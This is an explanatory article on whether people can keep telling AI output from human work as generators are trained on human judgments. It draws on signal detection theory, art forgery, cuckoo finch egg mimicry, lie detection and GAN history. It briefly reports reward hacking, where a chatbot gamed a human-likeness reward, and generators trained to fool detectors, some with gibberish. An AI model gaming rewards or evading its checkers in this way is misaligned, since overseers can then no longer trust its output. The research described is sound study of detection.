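# Can people keep detecting AI output when generators are trained on human judgments?

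## What it means to tell machine output from human work

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often mistake for human work. *Discernment* is a person's ability to tell that output from human work without a software detector. The term also covers the ability to tell an AI system's wrong answers from its right ones. When people recognise AI output, they usually do so by a *tell*, a feature they can perceive that is more common in AI output than in human work, such as an overused word or a hand with too many fingers. The open question is whether people can keep their discernment when developers can train a system on people's judgments of its output.

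One view is that people learn to recognize AI output as they see more of it. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) says that generators grow more realistic, but that viewers may also learn new cues and adjust their idea of what AI images look like. The best evidence for this comes from text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to label articles as human or AI. Four of them rarely or never used chatbots for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five often used chatbots in their writing work, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, though nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people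 with more experience of AI tools also made fewer errors on fake video. Neither experiment assigned experience at random, so practice may not be the whole cause. For example, people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up editing.

The opposing position is that developers can train generators to avoid whatever flaws people notice. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) described software that exposed fake face videos by their lack of blinking. People blink about 17 times a minute, but generators at the time had learned mostly from photographs of open eyes, as The Register's *The eyes have it* (2018) explained. Lyu warned in *Detecting deepfake videos in the blink of an eye* that forgers could add blinks by training on pictures of closed eyes. Developers have since fixed the flaw, according to the University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking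 society* (2023).

Something similar has happened with prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), trained writers judged human passages better written than AI passages 83% of the time. After the researchers trained the model further on books by the author it was imitating, that share fell to 38%. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) attributes such reversals partly to the extra training, which reduced clichés and other stylistic signs of AI writing and did not just mask them.

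These cases are only partial evidence. The 2018 case relied on software to notice the tell, and the writers said which passage they preferred rather than which one a machine wrote. The cases also leave open whether people will find another tell once one is removed. So far the public as a whole has not obviously done so. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, concludes that people in general do not reliably beat chance at telling AI output from human work.

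### How a generator learns from people

A *generator* is a model that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and produces new text, images, audio or video with similar patterns. A *discriminator* is a person or program that tries to distinguish generated items from real ones. An *adaptive generator* is one that developers change in response to the discriminator's judgments, so the clues that recently exposed its output may be the first to disappear.

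*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, such as the novelists' books above. It needs far less material than the original training did, and it can change a model's style a good deal.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people score highly. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would choose. The generator then writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers use a reward model because no team of raters could read everything a generator writes during training.

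A generator can raise its score without achieving what its designers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, where they rewarded a chatbot for replies that a second model rated as human. In early runs, the second model rated some of the chatbot's replies as more human than the replies humans had written, so the researchers capped the reward.

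Training on human judgments can use answers to different questions. Raters might be asked whether a person made something (a *human-likeness judgment*), which output they like better (a *preference judgment*), or whether an output is right (a *correctness judgment*). These judgments can favor different outputs. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) gives two chatbot replies to the question "how old are you?": "i am 30 years old" and "I am an AI and do not have a physical form". The first sounds more like a person but is false, and the user preferred the second. Preference and correctness agree in this example, but a rater who cannot check a medical answer may well prefer a confident wrong one to a hedged right one.

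The split between preference and human-likeness also appears in large datasets. Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like a text's tone is by how much more probability a language model assigns to the text after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across five datasets of people's choices between answers, the preferred answers had a less human-like tone. The differences were small, about 4% in the dataset with the widest gap, and for greetings people preferred the more human-like tone. Tone is also only one of the features that might reveal that a machine wrote a text.

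Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show why the split is more than an accident of these datasets. Suppose a model already gives each possible answer exactly as often as people do. Training on preferences then changes the frequencies like this:

frequency after training ∝ frequency among people × exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose half of all people answer a certain question curtly and half at length, and the long answer earns a reward higher by exactly β. The trained model will answer at length 73% of the time. Each answer might still pass for a person's, but long answers are now more common than they are among people, and a reader who sees enough answers can learn this difference. The frequencies stay the same only if every human answer earns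 the same reward.

Preference training could in principle make a model more like people, but only if people's preferences tracked exactly how the model differed from them. Yuan and colleagues looked for this in three preference datasets and found no consistent sign of it. They also trained two small language models only on human-written answers, weighting some answers more heavily than others. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to new human answers, whether the weights favoured answers people liked or ones they disliked. This result shows that the models fit human writing less well, but not that a reader would notice.

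Training a generator to sound human can make its output hard to tell from human writing. When Wang and colleagues asked people to pick the real user's message out of a pair, participants chose the trained chatbot's message 57% of the time in chat conversations and about half the time in Reddit threads. Correctness is a different target from human-likeness, since a correct answer can read like a person's or a machine's. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) treats correctness as a separate reward and compares training a model to be indistinguishable from a stronger model with training it to be correct.

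### Sensitivity and response bias

To tell whether people are getting better at detection, we need a measure that doesn't rise just because they become more suspicious and answer "AI" more often. Psychologists use measures from signal detection theory, which they first developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard definitions. In AI detection, each item gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. AI items seem more machine-like than human items on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge picks a cut-off, called the *criterion*, and answers "AI" for every item above it. That answer is a hit if the item is AI output and a false alarm if it is human work.

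*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the groups apart. *Response bias* is the judge's readiness to answer "AI", whatever the item. Its usual measure, c, is the distance from the criterion to the neutral point midway between the groups. A negative c means that the judge leans towards answering "AI".

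Suppose a judge answers "AI" to 70% of AI items and 40% of human items. The z values of these rates are 0.524 and −0.253, so d′, the difference between them, is about 0.78. After the judge takes a course on spotting AI, the two rates rise to 85% and 60%.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| AI items called "AI" | 70% | 85% |
| Human items called "AI" | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
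| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| Accuracy, half the items AI-made | 65% | 62.5% |
| "AI" verdicts that are right, 2% of items AI-made | 3.4% | 2.8% |

After the course, the judge catches more AI items but is no better at telling them from human work. The course moved the judge's cut-off for calling an item AI, but the two groups overlap as much as before. A test on AI items alone would show a gain of 15 points, even though accuracy on a balanced set of AI and human items fell.

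A d′ of 0.78 is not unusually low. People who judged 18 short videos each in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) averaged 0.66, with 62% accuracy and almost no bias. Accuracy can also mislead when people are much more skilled. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes two people who both have a d′ of 2.0. One scores 84% correct and the other scores 74%, only because the second says "yes" too readily.

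Real courses can produce results close to those of the invented one. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) gave 95 people a training session halfway through a test on faces. The share of AI faces they caught rose from 57% to 79%, but the share of real faces they judged correctly fell from 78% to 63%. Overall accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Those averages imply that d′ rose from roughly 0.9 to 1.1 while c fell from 0.30 to −0.24. So people learned something, but they caught most of the extra AI faces because they had become readier to call any face AI.

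Software judges have the same problem, sometimes severely. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of AI portraits, while people caught 85%, but the model also labeled 68% of the real photographs as AI. The implied d′ is about 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the people.

The measure depends on the assumptions that both groups of impressions follow a normal curve and have the same spread. If either assumption fails, d′ will change with the judge's bias even when the overlap stays the same. Researchers can check these assumptions with confidence ratings, but not with plain "AI" or "human" answers alone. A small change in d′ alongside a large change in bias, such as the gain Rehman and colleagues measured, therefore deserves some caution.

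### When AI items are rare

Most experiments show people equal numbers of real and generated items. Outside the laboratory the mix may be very different, which changes how likely a verdict is to be right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items, or 2%, are AI-made. Before the course, the judge from the example would flag 14 of the 20 AI items and 392 of the 980 human ones. Only 14 of these 406 "AI" verdicts, or about 3%, would be right.

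When AI output is rare, training that raises accuracy on a balanced test can also lower overall accuracy. Accuracy rose on the balanced test that Rehman and colleagues used, but if only 2% of faces were AI-generated, the rates they recorded would give an overall accuracy of 77% before training and 63% after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, make the same argument about a popular online game that teaches players to resist fake news. An earlier re-analysis had found that in most experiments the game made players more suspicious of all headlines without helping them tell true from false. Because people see more true news than false, spreading that suspicion widely would probably do more harm than good.

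### What keeping up would require

People can still detect AI output if their sensitivity stays above a useful level on new generators, including generators trained on the judges' own verdicts. A rising hit rate or a high score against an older generator is not enough to show this.

The d′ needed depends on the job. Suppose 2% of the items an office receives are AI-made, and it wants to catch 70% of them and wants half of the items it flags to be AI-made. It can then flag only 1.4% of human items, which takes a d′ of about 2.7. The five frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' experiments averaged 93% hits and 3% false alarms on their first batch of articles, which gives a higher d′ of about 3.3.

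Their later batches show why the definition has to include new generators. OpenAI released o1-pro while the experiments were running. The group's majority vote still caught 29 of the new model's 30 articles, but one reader, who had caught 87% of the first model's articles, caught 17% of o1-pro's. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses the right measure, d′, to report judges' sensitivity against GPT-4 and then GPT-5, and finds that it differs markedly between the two series.

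Neither experiment trained a generator on the judges' answers, which is the harder part of the requirement. Rehman and colleagues note that their own training material might help improve face generators, since it identifies the flaws that need fixing. No judge could beat chance against a generator that matched human output exactly, and theorists have worked on how close a generator must come before detection fails.

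*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud and political influence campaigns as well-documented uses of fake media. A single image can cause harm even without a campaign behind it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

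People who check the work of AI systems also depend on discernment, in their case to catch wrong answers. As the systems improve and errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the checkers' objections. The checkers may also face an adaptive generator without knowing it, since RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like them approve.

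## Forgers, cuckoos and liars: contests of imitation before generative AI

Art forgers, birds that lay eggs in other birds' nests, and ordinary liars were all trying to pass off imitations long before generative AI. Each contest has its own literature, and the detectors have fared very differently in the three.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

In 1937 a lawyer showed a painting of Christ at Emmaus to Abraham Bredius, an 83-year-old art historian and a leading authority on Johannes Vermeer. Bredius wrote in the *Burlington Magazine* that it was "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". The Boijmans Museum in Rotterdam acquired it the next year. The real painter was Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist of modest reputation, who went on to sell more "Vermeers", including one to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, as Essential Vermeer's *van meegeren* recounts.

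Van Meegeren had prepared for the tests his judges would use. According to the Winterthur museum's page *Han van Meegeren*, the only forensic check on a painting's age at the time was to swab it with alcohol and try to push in a heated needle. Oil paint normally takes about 50 years to harden fully. He spent four years on the problem and solved it by mixing his pigments with Bakelite, a synthetic resin, and baking the canvas. He painted over a genuine seventeenth-century picture to keep its cracks.

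He also chose a subject to suit the experts. They could have compared a forged domestic interior with real ones in museums, but they had little to compare with a religious scene based on Caravaggio. Scholars already suspected that Vermeer had visited Italy, and Bredius believed that Italian painting had influenced him, so the forgery supplied the evidence they were hoping for. Their idea of a Vermeer was also unreliable. A Rotterdam exhibition in 1935 had shown fifteen supposed Vermeers, of which about half were genuine, according to The New York Review of Books.

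Van Meegeren confessed to forgery before any expert had exposed him by looking at his pictures. The Dutch authorities arrested him in May 1945 for selling a supposed Vermeer to Göring, and he defended himself by saying that he had painted it. A committee under the chemist Paul Coremans then X-rayed the suspect works. *Counting Vermeer*, from the Dutch art history institute RKD, reports that van Meegeren's surfaces had many cracks that the X-rays did not show, whereas the surface cracks in a genuine old painting match those in its X-ray.

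### Goodman on learning to see a difference

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Languages of Art* (1968), imagined Rembrandt's *Lucretia* hanging beside a copy so good that he could not tell the two apart by looking, though laboratory tests had established which was which. He argued that the difference still mattered to him, because what people can see depends on practice as well as eyesight. Failing to see a difference today does not prove that they never will. People learn to tell identical twins apart by looking at them while someone names them. In the same way, knowing which picture is the copy is evidence that there may be a difference to learn, and each look at the labeled pair becomes training.

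This argument shows only that learning may be possible. Goodman wrote that it does not depend on anyone ever managing to see the difference. Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, objects that sorting pictures by author is work for an archivist and has little to do with aesthetic value, but this does not challenge the claim about learning.

Goodman then turned to van Meegeren. By the 1960s, he observed, even a moderately informed layperson was astonished that experts had ever taken van Meegeren's fakes for Vermeers. He attributed the change to the pictures available for comparison, not to any improvement in people's eyes. An expert in 1937 had to decide whether a single unfamiliar picture was close enough to the known Vermeers. Once experts accepted it, it counted as a known Vermeer, and the next fake had an easier standard to meet. After the exposure, historians removed the fakes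 from that group and could compare it with a second group, the known van Meegerens. Goodman thought that a few known van Meegerens would have saved the earlier experts from their mistakes.

Irvin (2007) argues in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* that undetected forgeries distort how people judge art, including work by artists other than the one forged, whereas known forgeries make people more perceptive. Critics now routinely notice the limp hands and inconsistent light in van Meegeren's paintings.

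Goodman's explanation depends on paintings being labeled genuine or fake. In this case the labels came from a confession and laboratory work, and they took time. The art historian Arie Bob de Vries cut his catalog of Vermeer's works from 43 to 35 between its 1939 and 1948 editions. One of van Meegeren's pictures, *The Procuress*, went to the Courtauld Institute in London as a fake in 1960, but chemical analysis didn't confirm it was one until 2011.

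The evidence that labels taught people to spot forgeries is also weaker than it looks. Goodman reported no test in which viewers judged pictures without being told which were fake, and flaws are easy to find in a painting one already knows to be fake. Keazor (2014), in *Das System Han van Meegerens*, notes that the quality of the forgeries fell sharply over seven years, so anyone who saw them together had some poor ones to learn from. The skill may not transfer to other pictures either. Goodman conceded that a layperson who easily spots a van Meegeren might still mistake the work of a quite inferior school for a Vermeer.

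### Cuckoo finches and their hosts

The cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays its eggs in the nests of small warblers. Its chicks usually outcompete all of the host's own, so a host that accepts the foreign egg can lose its whole brood. Hosts pierce and remove eggs that look wrong. The parasitic eggs that survive are those that most resemble the host's, so the copies become closer over generations, although no individual bird learns to make a better one.

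Hosts can respond by laying eggs that are harder to copy. Each female tawny-flanked prinia, the cuckoo finch's main host, always lays the same type of egg, but the types vary between females, from white through blue and olive to brick red, with varied markings. Biologists call such individual differences *signatures*. A female with a rare signature is safer because few parasites match it. If her type becomes common, parasites that match it will do better, and rarer types will then be safer.

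Spottiswoode and Stevens (2012), in *Host-Parasite Arms Races and Rapid Changes in Bird Egg Appearance*, measured this process at one site in Zambia. They compared 128 prinia eggs and 30 cuckoo finch eggs that a collector had gathered between 1969 and 2002, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, with 304 prinia eggs and 58 cuckoo finch eggs from 2007 to 2009. They recorded the light each shell reflected and used a model of bird vision to calculate how different any two eggs would look to a bird.

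In samples of equal size, the space of colors that the eggs covered had grown almost fourfold in each species. Blue had replaced red as the main color among the cuckoo finch eggs. The parasites' eggs also matched those of hosts from their own period best, as expected if the parasites were tracking the hosts. This difference was clear for the older prinia eggs but marginal for the recent ones, where it was usually not significant once sample sizes were equalized. Prinia and parasite eggs from the same period matched less closely in the recent set than in the older one, so the hosts may have been changing faster than the parasites.

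Dixit, Lund and colleagues (2023), in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system*, studied markings instead of color, in 414 prinia eggs and 162 cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. Prinia eggs have more complex patterns than cuckoo finch eggs, and prinias use that difference to reject foreign eggs. Over the 50 years, both species' patterns became more complex at similar rates. A statistical classifier using only complexity sorted 72% of the older eggs correctly and 70% of the recent ones, with no detectable change. Both projects observed changes without controlling their causes. Dixit and colleagues considered a warming climate as another explanation for the increase in complexity, but heat should have favored simpler markings.

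The researchers could reliably tell the two species' eggs apart, because prinia eggs always have fine scribbles of pigment and cuckoo finch eggs never do. Prinias still accept about a third of parasitic eggs, by a later estimate, so they cannot be using this tell consistently. A perfect tell can therefore persist through a long contest if the judges do not act on it, because the imitators then gain little by removing it.

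### Why signatures help

A host could also defend itself by noticing smaller differences. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, found that prinias had the most varied eggs and the crudest discrimination, while red-faced cisticolas, another warbler, had more uniform eggs but rejected foreign eggs on smaller differences. When the researchers simulated parasites laying at random, prinias rejected 49% of the parasitic eggs and cisticolas 52%, so signatures kept parasites out no better than sharp discrimination did.

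Sharp discrimination has another drawback. A female's own eggs vary slightly, so a host that rejects eggs over small differences will sometimes throw out one of its own. In signal detection theory, a stricter criterion produces more hits (foreign eggs rejected) but also more false alarms (own eggs rejected). A distinctive signature makes the average foreign egg look less like the host's own, so the host can reject more foreign eggs without a stricter criterion.

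*Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, the zitting cisticola, makes few errors of either kind. Its eggs fall into six distinct types, based on whether they are blue or white and how large and dark their markings are. The researchers replaced one egg in each of 90 nests with an egg from another zitting cisticola's nest. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. A bird rejected an egg of its own only once.

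Those foreign eggs were real zitting cisticola eggs, so the birds could not have detected them by a difference between species. Each bird only needed to know what its own eggs looked like, which hosts typically learn. If the six types are equally common and a parasite lays at random, its egg will match the host's eggs one time in six, even if the parasites as a group copy the hosts perfectly. From the appearance of actual cuckoo finch eggs, the researchers estimated that zitting cisticolas accept 15% of them and that prinias, whose eggs vary without clear types, accept 35%. They compared only four host species, so something else about zitting cisticolas could contribute to the result.

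### Why people are poor at detecting lies

People have had far more practice with liars than with forged paintings, but they detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which implies a d′ of about 0.2 and a tendency to believe speakers. The paper also reports an effect size, d, of about 0.40, but this is a different measure, which compares the average judge's margin over chance with how much judges differ from one another.

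Most such experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the same data to examine the consequences of this design. The proportion of lies affects accuracy, just as the proportion of AI output does in AI detection. If only one statement in ten were a lie, someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time but would catch no lies.

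Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. A meta-analysis of 108 studies found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students, and that confident people were no more accurate than others.

One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. Another explanation is that there are few right signs to look for. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the two explanations, starting with how 66 kinds of behavior related to people's judgments across 153 samples. People were most inclined to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Hartwig and Bond concluded that the main problem is the lack of good signs, since the impressions people act on are better than their stated beliefs about liars. An earlier review of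 158 possible signs of lying had found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak.

Training improves accuracy slightly, with trained judges outperforming untrained ones by about a third of a standard deviation across 30 controlled experiments. In the experiments that reported lies and truths separately, the gain was about 0.4 standard deviations on lies and close to zero on truths. The judges got no worse at recognizing truths, so they had not merely become more suspicious.

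Everyday practice teaches people less about detecting lies than a course does because they seldom find out which statements were lies. Listeners remember a successful lie as the truth, much as historians cataloged van Meegeren's fakes as Vermeers. When people do discover a lie, it is often later, from a document or another person, and by then they may have forgotten how the speaker looked and sounded. The liar can often see at once whether the listener believed the lie, and so has more chance to improve.

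### When detectors kept pace

The people who judged Van Meegeren's paintings failed to detect his forgeries while he could adapt to their judgments and they had no confirmed example of his work. Viewers learned to recognize his fakes only after they had labeled examples and he had stopped painting. He died within weeks of his conviction in 1947, two years before Coremans published the technical findings, so he could not correct the faults they described. His case gives no reason to think that viewers would have kept up with a forger who corrected such faults.

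The prinias kept pace with a parasite that kept adapting, because their own eggs changed too. Each female could also check a foreign egg against a standard that the parasites as a group could not match. The closest human equivalent is judging whether a message came from a particular person one knows well, which is a narrower task than judging whether any person wrote it. The birds kept pace only as a population, over many generations in which deceived parents lost their young, and they still accepted a high share of parasitic eggs.

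Labels alone would help people less in detecting lies than in detecting forgeries. Bredius might have avoided his mistake if he had seen a few known van Meegeren forgeries, because they had visible faults that he could have learned to spot. But if liars behave almost exactly like honest people, a listener would learn little even from being told after every conversation whether the speaker had lied.

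## Generators trained to fool software, then people, 2014–2023

In 2014 computer scientists turned the contest between imitator and judge into a training method that a computer could repeat thousands of times. This was much faster than the earlier contests, since Van Meegeren sold his forgeries one at a time and cuckoo finch eggs took decades to change. At first the imitator and the judge were both neural networks. Researchers later replaced the judge with paid listeners, and then with a model that predicted what readers would believe.

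### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, which soon became known as the GAN. They compared its generator to a team of counterfeiters and its discriminator to the police. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an item such as an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training repeats this cycle:

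1. The generator produces a batch of images from fresh random numbers.
2. The discriminator scores this batch and a batch of real images. Each image carries a label, so training can adjust the discriminator to give real images higher scores and generated ones lower scores.
3. The generator produces another batch, and the discriminator scores it.
4. The training program calculates how each small change to the generator would have altered those scores, and makes the changes that would have raised them.

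The generator never receives a real image. It improves only through the discriminator's scores, so training removes only the flaws that affect those scores. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity that the two networks push in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

D(x) is the discriminator's score for item x, and E is an average over real or generated items. The total is high when real items score near 1 and generated items near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. Early on, the generator's images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them all with near certainty, and small improvements barely change the total. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D(x) for its own images instead. This has the same end point but gives a much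 stronger signal at the start.

For any fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator. Suppose a certain image turns up with probability p_real among real images and p_generated among generated ones. It then contributes p_real × log D + p_generated × log(1 − D) to the total, and a little calculus shows that this is largest when

D = p_real / (p_real + p_generated)

If a certain kind of face is three times as common among photographs as among generated images, the best score for it is 0.75. A face that the generator never produces should score 1. When every image is equally probable in both groups, the best score is always 0.5, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

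Goodfellow and colleagues then asked which generator does best against this ideal discriminator. Substituting the formula into the total gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical. So the generator reaches the lowest possible total, −log 4, only if it produces every kind of image as often as it occurs in reality.

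The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best after every change to the generator. Real networks satisfy neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the method lacked guarantees in practice. They also described a typical failure, now called *mode collapse*, in which a generator trained for too long without updates to the discriminator can turn many different random inputs into the same image. That image may pass as real on its own, but comparing several outputs reveals the repetition.

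A software discriminator also responds to different features from those a person notices. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) describes a GAN whose discriminator had to name the object in each picture as well as tell real pictures from generated ones. Human annotators judged the resulting images better, probably because human vision is strongly tuned to features that identify an object and less sensitive to fine local patterns, so the extra task drew the discriminator towards features that people care about.

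*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that GANs, usually a model called StyleGAN2, supplied the fake faces in most research on human detection. Its experiment compared three GANs with two newer generators and found that faces from the more advanced models are not necessarily harder for people to detect. Even for images, a generator can be better at fooling software without being better at fooling people.

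### Training a chatbot on a discriminator's score

GANs were hard to apply to text at first. A GAN can improve an image by changing its pixels slightly, but it can't make a word better by changing it slightly. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) solved this problem with reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. Their chatbot wrote a whole reply to a line of dialogue, and its reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written the reply. Training otherwise worked much as in RLHF. They also kept retraining the discriminator on the chatbot's latest replies.

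A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which words made it good or bad. If someone asks the chatbot's name and it answers "I don't know", the word "I" should not be penalized, because "I am John" would have been a good reply. To score each word separately, the researchers had the chatbot complete every partial reply five times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions. Training was also unstable, because whenever the chatbot happened to get worse, the discriminator rejected everything it wrote, and the scores stopped showing which changes would help. The researchers solved this by mixing in ordinary training on human replies.

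Li and colleagues measured the result by training a separate evaluator to distinguish the chatbot's dialogues from human ones. Its error rate was 4.9% for a conventionally trained chatbot that always chose the most probable next word and 9.8% for the best version trained against the discriminator, compared with 50% for random guessing. The evaluator was imprecise, though. On four test cases where the researchers knew how a perfect evaluator would score, such as one in which both sets of dialogues came from humans, it was off by 19 percentage points on average.

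A much simpler change, having the conventional chatbot pick words at random in proportion to their probability, fooled the evaluator far more often, 37% of the time. Many of these replies were nonsense, and one mostly repeated the word "objects". The researchers had foreseen this and also tested whether a classifier could tell a chatbot's replies from human lines taken at random from other conversations. It could do so 95% of the time for the chatbot trained against the discriminator but only 68% of the time for the one that picked words at random. Irrelevant replies had raised the score without making the chatbot better at conversation.

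People took part only at the end, when they compared the new chatbot's replies with those of an earlier system. They preferred the new chatbot's reply 62% of the time and the earlier system's 18%, with the rest ties. In three-turn conversations, they preferred the new chatbot 72% to 10%. These preferences don't show whether anyone would have mistaken the chatbot for a person.

### Retraining the detector after every attack

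Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, set a generator against a detector to improve the detector. They wanted software that could reliably identify human replies on Reddit, and they worried that a chatbot could learn to exploit its weaknesses. They started with a detector trained to distinguish human replies from those of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot model, then alternated between attacking the detector and training it to resist the attacks.

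In the attack phase, reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot to raise the detector's scores until the detector's accuracy fell below a set threshold or the phase ran out of steps. In the defense phase, the detector trained on the new replies until its accuracy recovered. Gao and colleagues departed from the usual GAN procedure in two ways. They trained the detector on the replies from every earlier attack, not just the latest one. They also returned the chatbot to its original state before each attack, because a chatbot that had learned to fool the detector with gibberish was hard to steer back to fluent prose.

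The early attacks succeeded with gibberish. In the fifth round, a reply to the question of why anything exists began "Thou doth not know Jesus his brother", and the detector classified it as human-written. By the fortieth round, the replies looked more like real Reddit comments but were still odd. The detector's accuracy after each attack rose gradually, and after about 30 rounds it stayed above 75%.

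When Gao and colleagues ran the same contest in the usual GAN way, the detector learned to handle the latest attack but became vulnerable to older ones again. It always did worse than guessing on some earlier attack. A sign of AI output that disappears can come back, and a judge who has kept up with only the newest signs may miss it.

They also tested the detectors on the most successful of the attacks and on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose output neither detector had been trained on. The table compares the detector before and after the contest.

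| Source of the machine replies | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, picking words at random by probability | 46% | 70% |
| The most successful attack | 52% | 85% |
| GPT-3, always picking the most probable word | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-3, picking words at random by probability | 46% | 63% |

Some of the detector's skill transferred to GPT-3. But the detector did much better against a chatbot trained specifically to fool it than against GPT-3, which gave more varied replies and hadn't been trained against it. Practice against an adaptive generator therefore doesn't guarantee success against a better one.

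The contest also favored the detector, which received correct labels for every reply and retained information from every attack, while the chatbot started from scratch each time. Conditions outside the laboratory are closer to the reverse, since developers carry improvements from one model to the next and readers seldom learn which texts were machine-made.

### Listeners in the discriminator's place

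Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019) replaced the software discriminator with people in *HumanGAN*, because people hear some synthetic or processed sounds as a natural voice even though no speaker produces them. An ordinary GAN, even one that works perfectly, copies only the range of real voices, so it can never cover the wider range that listeners accept.

The difficulty was in the last step of the GAN cycle. A program can calculate how a small change to a sound would alter a software discriminator's score, because it has access to the discriminator's internal workings. It has no such access to a listener. Fujii and colleagues therefore estimated the effect by asking about pairs of sounds. They took a sound from the generator, drew a small random change, and made two versions, one with the change added and one with it subtracted. A listener heard both and said on a five-point scale which was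 more natural. The program converted the answer to a number from 1 (the version with the change added was clearly better) to −1 (the other version was clearly better). It then combined the answers for several random changes to the same sound:

direction of improvement ≈ (1 / 2σR) × sum of (answer × change)

Here R is the number of pairs per sound and σ is the typical size of a change. Suppose two numbers describe each sound. The first random change is (0.8, −0.3), and the listener clearly prefers the version with the change added, so the pair contributes (0.8, −0.3). The second change is (−0.5, 1.0), and the listener slightly prefers the version with it subtracted, an answer of −0.5, so the pair contributes (0.25, −0.5). Both contributions point toward raising the first number and lowering the second. Once the program has this direction for each sound, it can adjust the generator as in an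 ordinary GAN.

The experiment used a single Japanese vowel, /a/. Fujii and colleagues analyzed recordings of 199 female speakers and reduced the 513 numbers describing the vowel's spectrum to two that captured most of the variation between speakers. They copied every other property of the sound from one average speaker and stretched a five-millisecond slice to one second so that people could judge it. The generator was a small network with two hidden layers of four units each. In each of four training rounds, it produced 100 sounds and listeners compared five pairs for each sound, for a total of 2,000 comparisons.

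Before training, 96 listeners rated the naturalness of sounds from all over the two-dimensional space. The region with good ratings was clearly wider than the region the real speakers' sounds occupied. During training, the generator's sounds moved towards the better-rated parts of the space, although the program never used these earlier ratings to adjust the generator. Ratings also rose for sounds the generator made from new random numbers, so it had not just memorized 100 good sounds.

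However, the researchers had given the run a favorable start by redrawing the generator's initial settings at random until its first sounds covered well-rated parts of the map. Without that help, the method could easily stall. If the sounds began too far from anything speech-like, both versions in a pair would sound equally bad, and listeners' answers would not show which direction to move the generator. The size of the random changes also mattered, since listeners cannot hear a very small change and a very large one gives a misleading direction.

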